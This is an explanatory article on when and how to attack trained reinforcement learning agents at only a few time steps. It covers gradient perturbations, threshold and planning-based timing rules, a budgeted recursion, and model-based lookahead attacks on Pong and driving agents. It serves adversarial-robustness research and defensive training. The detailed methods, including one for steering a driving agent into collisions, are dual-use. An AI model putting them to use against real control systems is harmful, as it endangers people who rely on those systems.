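# Planned and learned timing of sparse attacks on reinforcement learning agents

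## What does it mean to attack a trained agent at only a few time steps?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and gradually learns to choose actions that bring more reward. Such agents play video games, steer simulated cars and control simulated robots. Most use neural networks, and a small, carefully computed change to a neural network's input can change its output. So an attacker who can tamper with what a trained agent observes can make it act badly.

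A sparse attack targets a trained agent at only a few of the time steps in an episode, such as one game or one drive. The attacker must therefore choose which steps to attack, a choice that doesn't arise when fooling an image classifier. The simplest attackers use a fixed rule that scores each step on its own. Others simulate the future, run an evolutionary search, or train a second agent to decide when to use a small number of attacks. These methods need more time and data, and it is not obvious in advance how much they improve on the fixed rule.

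### The agent, the task and the return

Researchers usually model the task as a Markov decision process, which Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) write as a tuple $(S, A, P, r, \gamma)$ in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Here $S$ is the set of states, $A$ the set of actions, $P$ the probability of each next state given the current state and action, $r$ the reward function, and $\gamma$ a discount factor, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi$ maps each state to an action or to a probability for every action. The return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects in an episode, usually with the discount applied. The goal of training is a policy with a high expected return.

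Pong, the Atari version of table tennis, is a convenient example because much of the early work on these attacks used it. It belongs to the Arcade Learning Environment, a standard test-bed with an emulator of the Atari 2600 console, and by 2013 a neural network played it better than an expert human, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). The player moves a paddle up and down one edge of the screen. The reward is −1 for missing the ball, +1 for getting it past the opponent, and 0 at every other step. In the set-up of *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), the game ends when one side has 21 points, so the undiscounted return lies between −21 and 21, and the agent picks one action for every four frames of video. The agent can choose from six actions, but Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, checked them by hand and found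 only three distinct effects: up, down and nothing.

Two further quantities matter for timing. The state value $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards if the agent follows its policy. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows its policy. When the ball is on the far side of the screen, moving up and moving down have almost the same action value, since the agent has plenty of time to correct a bad move. When the ball is about to arrive just above the paddle, the two action values differ much more, by about 2 if moving up goes on to win the point and moving down loses it.

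Most agents in the early studies were trained with one of two algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the value of each action and takes the action with the highest value. Asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C) trains a network that outputs action probabilities, alongside a "critic" that estimates the state value. The attacked agent is called the victim, and its policy no longer learns during the attack.

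### How a small change to the input changes the action

The attacker adds a perturbation to the observation before it reaches the victim's network. The network computes its action scores from the altered observation, and if the perturbation gives another action the highest score, the victim takes that action instead. The perturbation doesn't change the game itself. For example, it can make the victim move a paddle the wrong way without changing the ball's actual position.

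Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) gave the standard demonstration in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. They perturbed a single observation of a DQN agent playing Pong, and the agent missed the ball. The change was so small that it vanished when they converted the image to the usual 8 bits per pixel, so an attacker would have to alter the network's input directly rather than a stored 8-bit image. When they instead allowed large changes to a few pixels, the best perturbation was a fake ball, lower than the real one.

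*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the effect of such faint changes to the number of inputs. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs whose weights have average size $m$. Changing every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by $\epsilon m n$. A typical Pong agent takes in the last four images at 84 by 84 pixels, which makes 28,224 inputs, so a change of 0.001 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) can move the score by about 28 times the average weight size. Real networks are not linear, but the paper suggests that they are close enough to linear for small changes to add up in this way.

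Three methods for computing the perturbation come up again and again:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step: it shifts every input by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the network's loss, $d = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made a standard test, repeats smaller steps of this kind and pulls the result back into the allowed range after each one.
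- The C&W attack, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced, searches for the smallest change that forces one particular output.

The computation required rises steeply from FGSM to PGD to C&W. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) reports that FGSM takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, PGD takes tens to hundreds, and C&W takes thousands of backward passes or more. Attackers who time their attacks often use C&W anyway, because they want the victim to take one specific wrong action, called the induced action.

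### What the attacker can touch, and what the attacker knows

Some attackers change the victim's action after it has been chosen, instead of changing the observation. In *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019), the attacker adds a bounded amount to the victim's action at each step. For a car, this could mean a few degrees on the steering angle. Other attackers block the control signal. In *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who jams the channel between a controller and a machine such as a small drone. During the jamming, the motors keep applying the last command that got through. In Pong, altering the action would turn "up" into "down", and blocking updates would make the paddle keep doing whatever it did last.

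These differences affect how much the attacker has to decide. Perturbing an observation can fail because the network may not respond as the attacker hoped. Altering an action avoids that problem, though the limit on the size of the change may make it harmless. A jammer, which blocks updates, chooses only when to start and how long to continue, so this attack isolates the timing problem.

An attack also depends on what the attacker knows about the victim. A white-box attacker has the victim's weights and can compute gradients through its network, as FGSM, PGD and C&W all require. A black-box attacker, who can do neither, can instead train a substitute policy on the same task, compute perturbations against it, and hope that they carry over to the victim. Huang and colleagues tested this on four Atari games. The perturbations were less effective when the attacker knew less about the victim,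 but in most games they still cut the score significantly, even when the substitute was trained with a different algorithm. A black-box attacker can also estimate the victim's gradients by querying it, which takes hundreds to thousands of queries per perturbation, according to the survey.

### The formal problem

Suppose an episode has $T$ steps. For each step $t$ the attacker chooses a switch $b_t$, which is 1 for "attack" and 0 for "leave alone", and a perturbation $d_t$. The problem is then

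$$\min_{b,\,d}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right], \qquad a_t \sim \pi(s_t + b_t d_t),$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad b_t\in\{0,1\}, \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} b_t \le N .$$

The attacker aims to make the victim's expected return as small as possible while attacking in at most $N$ steps. The number $N$ is the attack budget, and the list of steps with $b_t = 1$ is the schedule. A separate limit $\epsilon$ usually caps the size of each $d_t$. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) set out an undiscounted version of this problem in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, and Sun and colleagues set out the discounted version. The formulation has changed little since. Fan, Lei and Chang (2025), in *Sharpening the Spear*, pose nearly the same problem for driving agents, except that their attacker maximises its own reward, which is designed around causing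 collisions.

Solving it exactly is out of the question for any task of interest. The switches are all-or-nothing, so there is no gradient to follow from one schedule to a better one. Worse, every successful attack changes the states that come after it, and the best perturbation for step 60 depends on what happened at step 50. The number of schedules is also large even when the budget is tiny. Sun and colleagues report a 400-step episode in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. An attacker with exactly three attacks to place in it has

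$$\binom{400}{3}=\frac{400\times 399\times 398}{6}=10{,}586{,}800$$

schedules to choose from. With five attacks there are about 83 billion.

The attacker must choose which actions to induce as well as when to attack. In Pong the victim has two wrong moves available at each step, so three attacks allow eight combinations of induced actions for every schedule. In TORCS the steering angle is continuous. Sun and colleagues try 200 values of it, so three attacks allow eight million combinations per schedule. Checking each combination requires playing out the rest of the episode, perhaps several times if the environment is random.

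Nearly everyone therefore splits the problem in two. "When to attack" means choosing the switches, and "how to attack" means choosing the perturbations, for which methods already exist from image classification. Papers draw the line between the two differently. Lin and colleagues use a timing rule that picks only the step, and the induced action is always the one the victim's policy ranks lowest. Sun and colleagues use a timing method that picks both the step and the induced action, and they use C&W only to compute the pixel changes. The second approach is harder to search, but I think it suits a game like Pong better, because whether a moment is worth attacking depends on what the victim does next. A paddle that stops may still catch the ball, but one that moves away will miss it.

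### Fixed rules for choosing the steps

The simplest schedule is to attack every step, as Huang and colleagues did. In many cases, an FGSM perturbation of 0.001 per pixel cut the agent's score by half or more. Their results don't show how many of those attacks contributed to the drop.

The obvious way to attack fewer time steps is to attack every $n$th one. Kos and Song tried this by perturbing every tenth frame of an A3C agent's games of Pong, about 125 frames per episode, and found that it was not particularly effective. They then tried perturbing a frame only if the critic's estimate of the state value for the unaltered frame exceeded 1.4, in order to disrupt the agent when it was close to scoring. This attack perturbed about 120 frames per episode and did far more damage. Since the two attacks perturbed almost the same number of frames, the difference must come mostly from the timing,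 though the comparison covers only one game and one training algorithm.

A high state value is still an imperfect guide to when to attack, because the attacker needs a moment when the victim's choice of action matters. Once the ball has passed the opponent's paddle, for example, the victim is certain to score, so its state value is high, but the attacker can't prevent the point by changing the victim's actions.

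The strategically-timed attack of Lin and colleagues aims at exactly that. It scores each step by the gap between the victim's most and least preferred actions,

$$c(s_t)=\max_a \pi(s_t,a)-\min_a \pi(s_t,a),$$

and attacks when the score is at least a cutoff $\beta$. If the victim gives three actions probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the score is 0.88. If it gives them 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, the score is 0.03. A DQN agent has action values in place of probabilities, so the attacker first converts them with a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive ones that sum to 1. Having picked a step, the attacker uses C&W to make the victim take its least preferred action.

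Lin and colleagues illustrate the rule with a game of Pong. At step 84, the ball is about to reach the paddle's side, the rule's score is above the cutoff, and a small perturbation turns "up" into "down", so the victim misses. At step 25, the ball is far away, the rule's score is low, and a perturbation makes no difference to the reward. They tested the attack on DQN and A3C agents in five Atari games (Pong, Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest, Q\*bert and Chopper Command), varying $\beta$ to change how often the attack struck. On average, it did as much harm as attacking every step while attacking only 25% of them.

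This 2017 result made the preference gap the rule that later methods had to improve on. Lin and colleagues compared their attack with attacking every step, not with attacking a random quarter of the steps, so the 25% figure does not show how much of the reduction in attacks comes from good timing. The cutoff is also awkward to use because it influences the number of attacks without fixing it, and the attacker must set it by hand, as *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out. The same paper notes that some attackers who care most about stealth do nearly the opposite and attack only when the action values are close together. Other rules use a different score, such as the entropy of the action probabilities.

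Sun and colleagues' deeper objection is that the rule depends only on the current step, not on what happens afterward. The score measures how strongly the victim prefers one action, and Lin and colleagues take a strong preference as a sign that the action is critical. This is often true, but a policy can also strongly prefer an action that hardly matters, and the score doesn't distinguish the two cases. Sun and colleagues also call attacking a quarter of the episode "still too heavy" (100 attacks on a 400-step drive), and note that the score has no meaning for agents with continuous actions, which have no short list of actions to compare.

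### Why attack so rarely?

The most common reason given for attacking at only a few time steps is to avoid detection. Lin and colleagues argue that an attacker who perturbs every observation is more likely to be caught, and Sun and colleagues add that a victim could detect and correct altered inputs if there were too many.

Another reason to attack at only a few steps is to save computation or energy. A C&W perturbation takes thousands of passes through the network, and the attacker has to finish it before the victim acts. A threshold rule avoids most of that work, but the attacker must still run the victim's network once at every step to compute the score. Haroon and colleagues show that a jammer with a constant-power transmitter uses energy in proportion to the number of steps it blocks. Saving computation does not always make an attack harder to detect, however. In one experiment, Kos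 and Song computed a new perturbation only every tenth frame and reused it on the nine frames in between. This worked as well as computing a new one for every frame and needed a tenth of the computation, but it still altered every frame the victim saw.

An attacker may also be unable to reach the victim's input at every step, and Kos and Song remark that an attack is easier to carry out if it needs fewer injections. Fan and colleagues also consider the defender. They want attacks that driving agents can be trained against, and they warn that perturbing the whole drive wastes computation and can leave the retrained agent overly conservative.

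## Why can the best moments not be chosen one at a time?

An attack at step 50 changes what happens next in the game and leaves the attacker with one fewer attack to use at step 60. A threshold rule ignores both effects. The attacker has to compare each attack with everything it could do later instead. Attacking is therefore a sequential decision problem, much like the one the victim was trained on.

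### The attacker's own decision process

As long as the victim's policy stays fixed, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment, because it responds to each observation by a rule that never changes. Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, used this to write the attacker's problem as a Markov decision process. Its states are the victim's states. The attacker's action in state $s$ is to choose an altered state $\bar s$, within distance $\epsilon$ of $s$, for the victim to see. The victim then picks its action as if it were in $\bar s$, while the environment carries on from $s$:

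$$\bar P(s'\mid s,\bar s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid \bar s)\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

The attacker's reward is the negative of the victim's, so the optimal policy in this process is the most damaging attack. An attacker who knows the victim and the environment can compute this policy with standard planning methods, while one who knows neither can learn it by reinforcement learning.

*Adversarial Policies* (2019) makes the same reduction for an attacker who controls an opponent in a two-player game. It argues that a fixed victim is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extends the reduction to attackers who alter states, observations, actions and rewards in any combination. It divides each time step into four moments, one for each kind of alteration, and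 adds whatever has already happened within the step to the attacker's state. The new process is only polynomially larger than the original, so an attacker who can list all the states can compute an optimal attack in polynomial time.

Russo and Proutiere limit the size of each perturbation, but their attacker may perturb every step. If the number of attacks is capped, the state must also include the number $k$ of attacks left, because the same Pong position can call for different decisions depending on whether the attacker has one attack left or five. The state needs no other information about the past, since $s$ already includes the effects of earlier attacks on the game and $k$ accounts for how many have been used.

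Keeping to the budget only on average is a poor substitute for tracking $k$. In one example from *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a policy that meets the budget on average uses twice the budget with probability 1/4. Lowering the limit on the average until the policy can never exceed the budget leaves it with no reward.

### The budgeted recursion

Let $W_k(s)$ be the lowest expected return the attacker can force on the victim from state $s$ onwards with $k$ attacks left. If the episode has a fixed length, $s$ includes the time step. To keep the notation short, suppose the victim always takes action $\pi(s)$ in state $s$. An action $a'$ is inducible in $s$ if some allowed perturbation makes the victim take it.

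With no attacks left, the attacker can only watch, so $W_0(s)=V(s)$, the victim's ordinary state value. With $k\ge 1$ the attacker has two options:

- It can leave the step alone. The victim collects $r(s,\pi(s))$, and the attacker still has $k$ attacks in the next state.
- It can attack and induce $a'$. The victim collects $r(s,a')$, and the attacker has $k-1$ attacks in the next state.

The attacker takes whichever option leaves the victim with less:

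$$W_k(s)=\min\Big\{\,r(s,\pi(s))+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[W_k(s')],\;\; \min_{a'\ \text{inducible}}\big(r(s,a')+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[W_{k-1}(s')]\big)\Big\}.$$

In the first term $s'$ follows from $\pi(s)$, and in the second from $a'$. The calculation starts with $W_0$, uses it to find $W_1$, and continues up to $W_N$. For an episode of fixed length, each $W$ takes one sweep from the last step back to the first.

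The recursion becomes easier to read after some rearranging. Write $s'_\pi$ for the next state if the attacker does nothing and $s'_{a'}$ for the next state after an attack. Attacking is better exactly when

$$r(s,\pi(s))+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[W_{k-1}(s'_\pi)]-\min_{a'}\big(r(s,a')+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[W_{k-1}(s'_{a'})]\big)\;>\;\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[W_{k-1}(s'_\pi)-W_k(s'_\pi)\big].$$

The left side is the loss that an attack would cause now. The right side is the benefit of saving that attack for later, measured by how much further the victim's return would fall if the attacker entered the next step with $k$ attacks rather than $k-1$. Both sides assume that the attacker makes the best use of the other $k-1$ attacks. The attacker should strike now when the left side is larger.

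This is still a threshold rule, but the cutoff changes with the state, the time remaining and the number of attacks left. Control theorists found a moving cutoff for jammers well before anyone attacked deep reinforcement learning agents. *Optimal control in the presence of an intelligent jammer with limited actions* (2010) studies a contest between a controller and a jammer who can block the control signal only a limited number of times. According to the summary in Gupta, Langbort and Başar's *One-Stage Control Over an Adversarial Channel with Finite Codelength*, the optimal jammer strikes when the system's state exceeds a cutoff that depends on the time step and the jamming so far. The controller in the 2010 paper also plays optimally instead of following a fixed policy, and the system is linear with a single state variable.

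### Where the recursion comes from

Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, proved a more general version while working on a different problem. They wanted plans that hold up when the model behind them is partly wrong. Earlier work on robust planning assumed that every uncertain number could take its worst value at once, which leads to overcautious plans. Mannor and colleagues instead let an imaginary opponent, called Nature, change the rewards and transition probabilities at no more than $D$ steps. With $d$ deviations left at step $t$, the value of the best plan is

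$$v_t(s,d)=\max_a\,\min\big\{\,q^{\text{model}}_t(s,a;\,d),\;\; q^{\text{worst}}_t(s,a;\,d-1)\,\big\}.$$

Each term in the braces is the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. The first term uses the rewards and probabilities that the model predicts. The second uses the most harmful ones that Nature may substitute. Substituting them uses up one deviation, so the second term drops out when $d=0$. Nature deviates only when that lowers the total. An attack fits this scheme if "deviating" means replacing the reward and transition probabilities of $\pi(s)$ with those of an inducible action. Since the victim's policy is fixed, the maximum over $a$ disappears, and the equation reduces to the recursion for $W_k$.

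The proof treats planning as a game in which the decision maker and Nature take turns, with $d$ as part of the state. Mannor and colleagues also cover endless tasks with discounted rewards, where adding $d$ to the state still works. They also cover partial deviations, in which a small change uses up only a fraction of the allowance. This case resembles a magnitude budget, and solving it requires dividing the remaining allowance into discrete levels.

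Their simulation shows how the cap helps a defender. A shop orders stock for 100 days and expects about ten customers a day, but a rush occasionally brings in twenty at once. A stocking policy designed for a suitable number of rushes, such as the expected number, did about as well as the optimal policy. Policies designed for no rushes or for a rush every day did worse. This supports Fan and colleagues' warning about training driving agents against constant attack.

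Mannor and colleagues also distinguish between an opponent who adapts and one who commits in advance, which matters for attackers too. Suppose a coin flip early in the episode decides whether the victim will be vulnerable at step 10 or at step 20, and the attacker has one attack. A schedule fixed beforehand hits the right step half the time, while an attacker who watches the game hits it every time. The recursion describes the attacker who watches, because it gives a decision for every combination of $s$ and $k$, and the schedule is determined as the episode unfolds. The adaptive version is also easier to solve. It can be solved with a backward sweep, whereas finding the best plan against a Nature that must choose the deviating states in advance is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in general.

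### With a single attack, the problem is when to stop waiting

When $N=1$, the victim plays normally after the attack, so the second term of the recursion is just the lowest action value among the inducible actions. The damage from attacking in state $s$ is then

$$G(s)=Q(s,\pi(s))-\min_{a'\ \text{inducible}}Q(s,a').$$

With exact action values, the attacker can therefore calculate how much a single attack at each step would reduce the victim's expected return. These values also avoid one weakness of Lin and colleagues' preference gap, which can be large even when the choice of action hardly affects the return.

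What remains is an optimal stopping problem. Write $D_1(s)=V(s)-W_1(s)$ for the most damage that one attack can do from $s$ onwards. Subtracting the recursion from $V(s)$ gives

$$D_1(s)=\max\big\{G(s),\;\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[D_1(s'_\pi)]\big\}.$$

At each step, the attacker either attacks or waits for a step where an attack would do more damage. If nothing in the environment is random, the attacker can watch one undisturbed episode, compute the discounted damage an attack would do at every step, and pick the step where it is largest. Otherwise, the attacker has to decide without knowing what will happen later.

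Suppose an attacker has one attack left and four steps in which to use it. There is no discounting, and the damage an attack would do at each step is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 10 points. At the last step the attacker should accept any damage, so its cutoff is 0. One step earlier, waiting yields 5 points on average, so the cutoff is 5. The cutoff is 6.25 with two steps still to come and about 6.95 with three. An attacker that kept the cutoff at 6.95 throughout would fail to use its attack in almost a quarter of episodes.

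An early attack can also prevent a more damaging one later. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) uses small decision processes to prove that several common one-step attacks can miss the strongest attack. In one such process, with numbers added here for illustration, the victim first chooses between stopping with 4 points and continuing to a second choice between 10 points and 0. Without an attack, it continues and collects 10. An attack on the first choice makes it lose 6 points, and an attack on the second makes it lose 10. A threshold rule with a cutoff of 5 attacks the first choice, so the victim stops with 4 points and never reaches the second. The stronger attacker waits for the second choice and leaves the victim with 0.

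### With two or more attacks, the attacks interact

In a simple example, a driving agent passes through four steps, A, B, C and D, in that order, with no discounting. Each attack at A or B makes the car brake for no reason and lose 1 point. An attack at C makes the car drift to the edge of its lane, which loses no points by itself because the agent steers back at the next step. An attack at D is also harmless if the car is in the middle of the lane, but if the car is at the edge, the attack makes it hit a barrier and lose 10 points.

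With $N=2$, the exact one-step scores are 1 at A, 1 at B, 0 at C and 0 at D. An attacker who uses these scores picks A and B and does 2 points of damage, while one who follows the recursion does 10. The table, worked out from right to left, gives the most damage still available at each point.

| Attacks left | Before A | Before B | Before C | Before D, car at the edge | Before D, car in the middle |
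|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If the attacker uses one of its two remaining attacks at A, it gains 1 point. The other attack is worth 1 more at B, for a total of 2. Waiting keeps both attacks, which together are worth 10, so the attacker waits at A and, for the same reason, at B. It then attacks at C and D.

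With three attacks, the best damage is 11, from one attack at A or B and the other two at C and D. Choosing attacks by their one-step scores still does only 2 points of damage, at A and B, whether the third attack goes to C or D. The cutoff at A rises and then falls as the budget grows. With one attack left, keeping it is worth 1 point. With two, keeping the second is worth 9, because both C and D can then be attacked. With three, keeping the third is worth 1.

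The one-step scores in the example are already exact, so better estimates would not help. They measure the damage from one attack followed by normal play, which is also what the myopic attacker in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* tries to maximise. The score at D jumps to 10 once the car is at the edge, but an attacker who relies on one-step scores has no reason to put the car there. Lowering the cutoff to 0 also fails, because A and B come first and the attacker uses up the budget on them.

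One attack can also make another redundant. In Pong, a single well-timed attack may make the paddle miss the ball, so a second attack on the same ball adds nothing. The damage from a set of attacks can therefore be less than the sum of their separate scores. It can also be more, as with C and D, which work only as a pair. Haroon and colleagues note that the best schedule for some jamming problems likewise groups the attacks together.

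The example is built to make the gap large, and how often real tasks contain anything like C and D is an empirical question. Russo and Proutiere provide some evidence that looking ahead matters. In a 6-by-6 grid, the victim had to reach one of two corners, and their optimal attack kept it from ever arriving from most starting cells. Under a gradient attack modelled on that of Huang and colleagues, the victim still arrived from many of those cells, taking up to 11 steps. A gradient attack that pushed the victim towards its lowest-valued action came closer to the optimum but did not reach it. In Cartpole, a simulated pole-balancing task, a trained attacker cut the return by about 16% on average, compared with about 6% for the gradient attack. All these attackers interfered at every step, so the differences show the value of choosing perturbations with the future in mind but do not isolate the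 effect of timing.

### Why image inputs rule out an exact solution

Lin and colleagues point out that an episode of $L$ steps allows $2^L$ patterns of attacking and not attacking, and Fan and colleagues also describe complexity that rises rapidly with episode length. The recursion avoids this growth because its running time, as derived by Mannor and colleagues, is proportional to the number of steps and to the number of deviations allowed. Going from three attacks to five on a 400-step drive therefore adds little work, even though it adds billions of possible schedules. However, the recursion needs a table with an entry for every state.

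A full calculation of this kind is feasible in a very small world. In *Optimal Cost Constrained Adversarial Attacks For Multiple Agent Systems*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023) carried one out with the unspent budgets included in the state. Two attackers falsified the locations that two victims perceived as they moved around a circle of three locations for five steps. The victims earned about 51% as much reward as they did without attacks, and roughly 61% as much as they did when the attackers acted at random. Even this toy problem has up to 9,801 combinations of true locations, perceived locations and unspent budgets at each step. The budgets were also large enough for the attackers, between them, to hit both victims at every step, so the result shows that the calculation works but gives little evidence about timing when attacks are scarce.

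A Pong agent's input has 28,224 pixel values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible inputs has about 68,000 digits. Only a tiny fraction of them can occur in a game, but that is still far too many for a table, and even one entry would be hard to fill in. The attacker needs the probabilities of the next state, which it usually doesn't know. It has to find out which actions it can induce, which can require a compute-heavy C&W search for each candidate. It also needs accurate values for the strange positions that attacks produce, such as a car at the edge of its lane. The victim's own value estimates may be unreliable there because it rarely visited such positions in training.

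Sun, Zheng and colleagues describe the same obstacle for attackers that learn. If the attacker chooses altered images directly, it has as many possible states and actions as the victim has possible images, and learning becomes intractable. They make the set of actions manageable by having the attacker learn which change in the victim's behaviour to aim for, then using a gradient method to find the image. When the victim always takes its top-ranked action, the attacker just chooses a target action, and Atari games have at most 18. The recursion above also takes its minimum over induced actions instead of images, for much the same reason. But the number of states stays as large as before.

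Russo and Proutiere call the attack problem intractable beyond toy cases. They got around this in Pong by reducing the screen to four numbers, two for the position of the ball and one for each paddle. The attacker could shift one of these by a single pixel, and after 500 episodes of training it had lowered the victim's score from the maximum to nearly −20. This works because four numbers can describe the positions of everything that matters in Pong, whereas there is no obvious way to summarize a view of traffic like this.

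Practical attackers therefore approximate the recursion. An attacker with a model of the environment can simulate a few steps ahead from the current state, without needing a table of all states. An evolutionary search tries many candidate attacks and keeps the most damaging ones. An attacker can also train a policy to learn from experience when to attack, preferably with the number of remaining attacks as an input.

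## How does an attacker look ahead with a learned model of the environment?

An attacker that plans by simulation needs a dynamics model, a learned function that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Starting from the victim's current state, the attacker uses the model to run one simulation of each attack it is considering. It compares the final states of these simulations before deciding whether to interfere with the real episode.

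### The enchanting attack

Lin and colleagues introduced the "enchanting attack" in the same 2017 paper as the strategically-timed attack, and they believe it was the first planning-based attack on a deep reinforcement learning agent. It tries to lead the victim to a state the attacker has chosen, $H$ steps from now. An attacker might use it to steer a self-driving car into an obstacle.

The attacker plans as if it could dictate the victim's actions, then uses perturbations to make the victim follow the plan. At every time step it does the following:

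1. It samples 2,000 sequences of $H$ actions.
2. It runs each sequence through a video prediction model, which generates the frame that the game would show at the end, and measures the distance between that frame and the target frame.
3. It keeps the 400 sequences that come closest, adjusts its sampling probabilities to favour sequences like them, and samples again, for five rounds in total. This procedure is known as the cross-entropy method.
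4. It takes the best sequence from the last round, uses C&W to induce the first action in it, and plans again from whatever state results.

Replanning at every step protects the attacker if a perturbation fails. The video model learns from recorded games and needs no information about the victim, so only the C&W search depends on the victim's weights. But planning takes a lot of computation. Five rounds of 2,000 sequences make 10,000 simulations, so with $H=40$ the model must predict 400,000 frames before each action if it generates one frame at a time.

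Lin and colleagues generated target states at random to avoid choosing them by hand. They let the victim play to some point in a game, saved the game, took $H$ random actions, and recorded the state they reached. Then they restored the saved game and tried to lead the victim to that state. When $H$ was below 40, the victim ended up close enough to the target more than 70% of the time in Pong, Ms. Pac-Man and Q\*bert. The attack did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, which have several randomly moving enemies that the video model could not predict well.

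The enchanting attack doesn't solve the timing problem, because it perturbs all $H$ steps and someone has to choose the target and the starting point. Its success rate measures how well the attacker can steer the victim, not how much return the victim loses. A few random actions may not take the game far from where the victim was already heading, and Lin and colleagues don't report how often an unattacked victim reaches the target.

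### Why long predictions go wrong

A model that looks many steps ahead has to predict each state from its own previous prediction, so its errors build up. If every step magnified the error by 10%, the error would grow by a third over three steps and about 45-fold over 40. *At Human Speed* (2018), a paper on game-playing agents with human-like reaction delays, warns of this compounding and adds that searching for the best plan makes it worse, because the search is likely to exploit flaws in the model. A planner that compares thousands of action sequences and keeps the one with the best predicted result will tend to keep sequences whose results the model has overestimated. The paper also found that, in a real-time fighting game, its predictive model already took a lot of computation to run, and a slightly larger configuration was too slow to keep up with the game.

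Long plans also need many perturbations to succeed in a row. If each one works 99% of the time, a run of 40 succeeds only 67% of the time. Replanning after each step partly helps, but it can't undo a mistake that has already put the target out of reach. Sun and colleagues say the enchanting attack has a low success rate, and they blame both inaccurate predictions and failed perturbations. Their own planner looks only two or three steps ahead.

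### The critical-point attack, step by step

Sun and colleagues' critical-point attack does not use a target state. The attacker simulates the next $M$ steps with and without interference, and attacks if the difference in danger exceeds a cutoff $\Delta$. It measures danger with a divergence function $T$, which maps a state to a single number. For a car, $T$ is the distance from the centre of the road. The attacker fixes $\Delta$, the horizon $M$ and the budget $N$ in advance. $N$ is the number of consecutive steps it will attack, and $M$ must be at least $N$.

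Before the attack, the attacker trains a dynamics model $\mathcal P(s_t,a_t)\mapsto s_{t+1}$ by minimising the squared error of its one-step predictions. Sun and colleagues used about 20 million frames for training and another 5 million for testing, all from the victim's training run. Few real attackers would have access to such data. These frames probably helped the model, though, because they include crashes and near misses from early in training that a fully trained agent rarely produces.

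During the episode, the attacker repeats the following procedure at each time step $t$:

1. It runs the model forward $M$ steps with the victim choosing every action. The result, $s_{t+M}$, is the baseline.
2. It lists every possible sequence of $N$ induced actions.
3. For each sequence, it runs the model forward again from $s_t$, using the induced actions for the first $N$ steps and the victim's own choices for the remaining $M-N$. The result is $s'_{t+M}$.
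4. It compares the two end states by computing
$$\mathrm{DAM}=\big|\,T(s'_{t+M})-T(s_{t+M})\,\big|,$$
which Sun and colleagues call the Danger Awareness Metric.
5. If a sequence gives a value above $\Delta$, the attacker uses C&W to induce those actions over the next $N$ steps. Otherwise it leaves the victim alone and starts again at $t+1$.

In one example drive, the attacker waited at step 36 because no steering angle would have pushed the car far enough from its normal path. It attacked at step 64, when one angle would have put the car in serious danger by step 67.

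The procedure is a rough version of the budgeted recursion. It uses the change in $T$ after $M$ steps in place of the return the victim would lose from an attack now, and the fixed cutoff $\Delta$ in place of the value of saving attacks for later. Because the attacker tests whole sequences, it can find attacks that work only in combination, such as the pair at C and D in the earlier driving example, which pushes the car to the edge of its lane and then into a barrier.

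The same example shows why $M$ sometimes has to be larger than $N$. Suppose the attacker has two attacks and measures danger by the car's distance from the middle of the lane. With $M=2$, the attacker's simulation from B shows that attacking at B and C would leave the car at the edge of the lane. If that distance exceeds $\Delta$, the attacker attacks at B and C, and the victim steers back to safety at D. With $M=3$, the simulation from B includes this recovery, so the attacker waits one more step and finds the crash.

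### What the search costs

In TORCS, Sun and colleagues set $N=1$ and $M=3$. One wrong turn of the wheel was enough to cause a collision, but the effect usually took a couple of steps to appear. Testing each of the 200 steering angles over three steps takes 600 predictions per time step, plus three for the baseline. An attacker that found no moment to attack in a 400-step drive would make about 241,000 predictions.

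That is feasible because the model is a small network with four hidden layers and the attacker can process all 200 angles in parallel. The attacker needs only one C&W search, at the step it attacks. But the number of predictions grows as $k^N M$, where $k$ is the number of possible induced actions. With the horizon still at three, two attacks would take 120,000 predictions per time step and three attacks would take 24 million. Pong needs far fewer predictions because it has only six actions. Two attacks allow 36 sequences, or 72 predictions with $M=2$.

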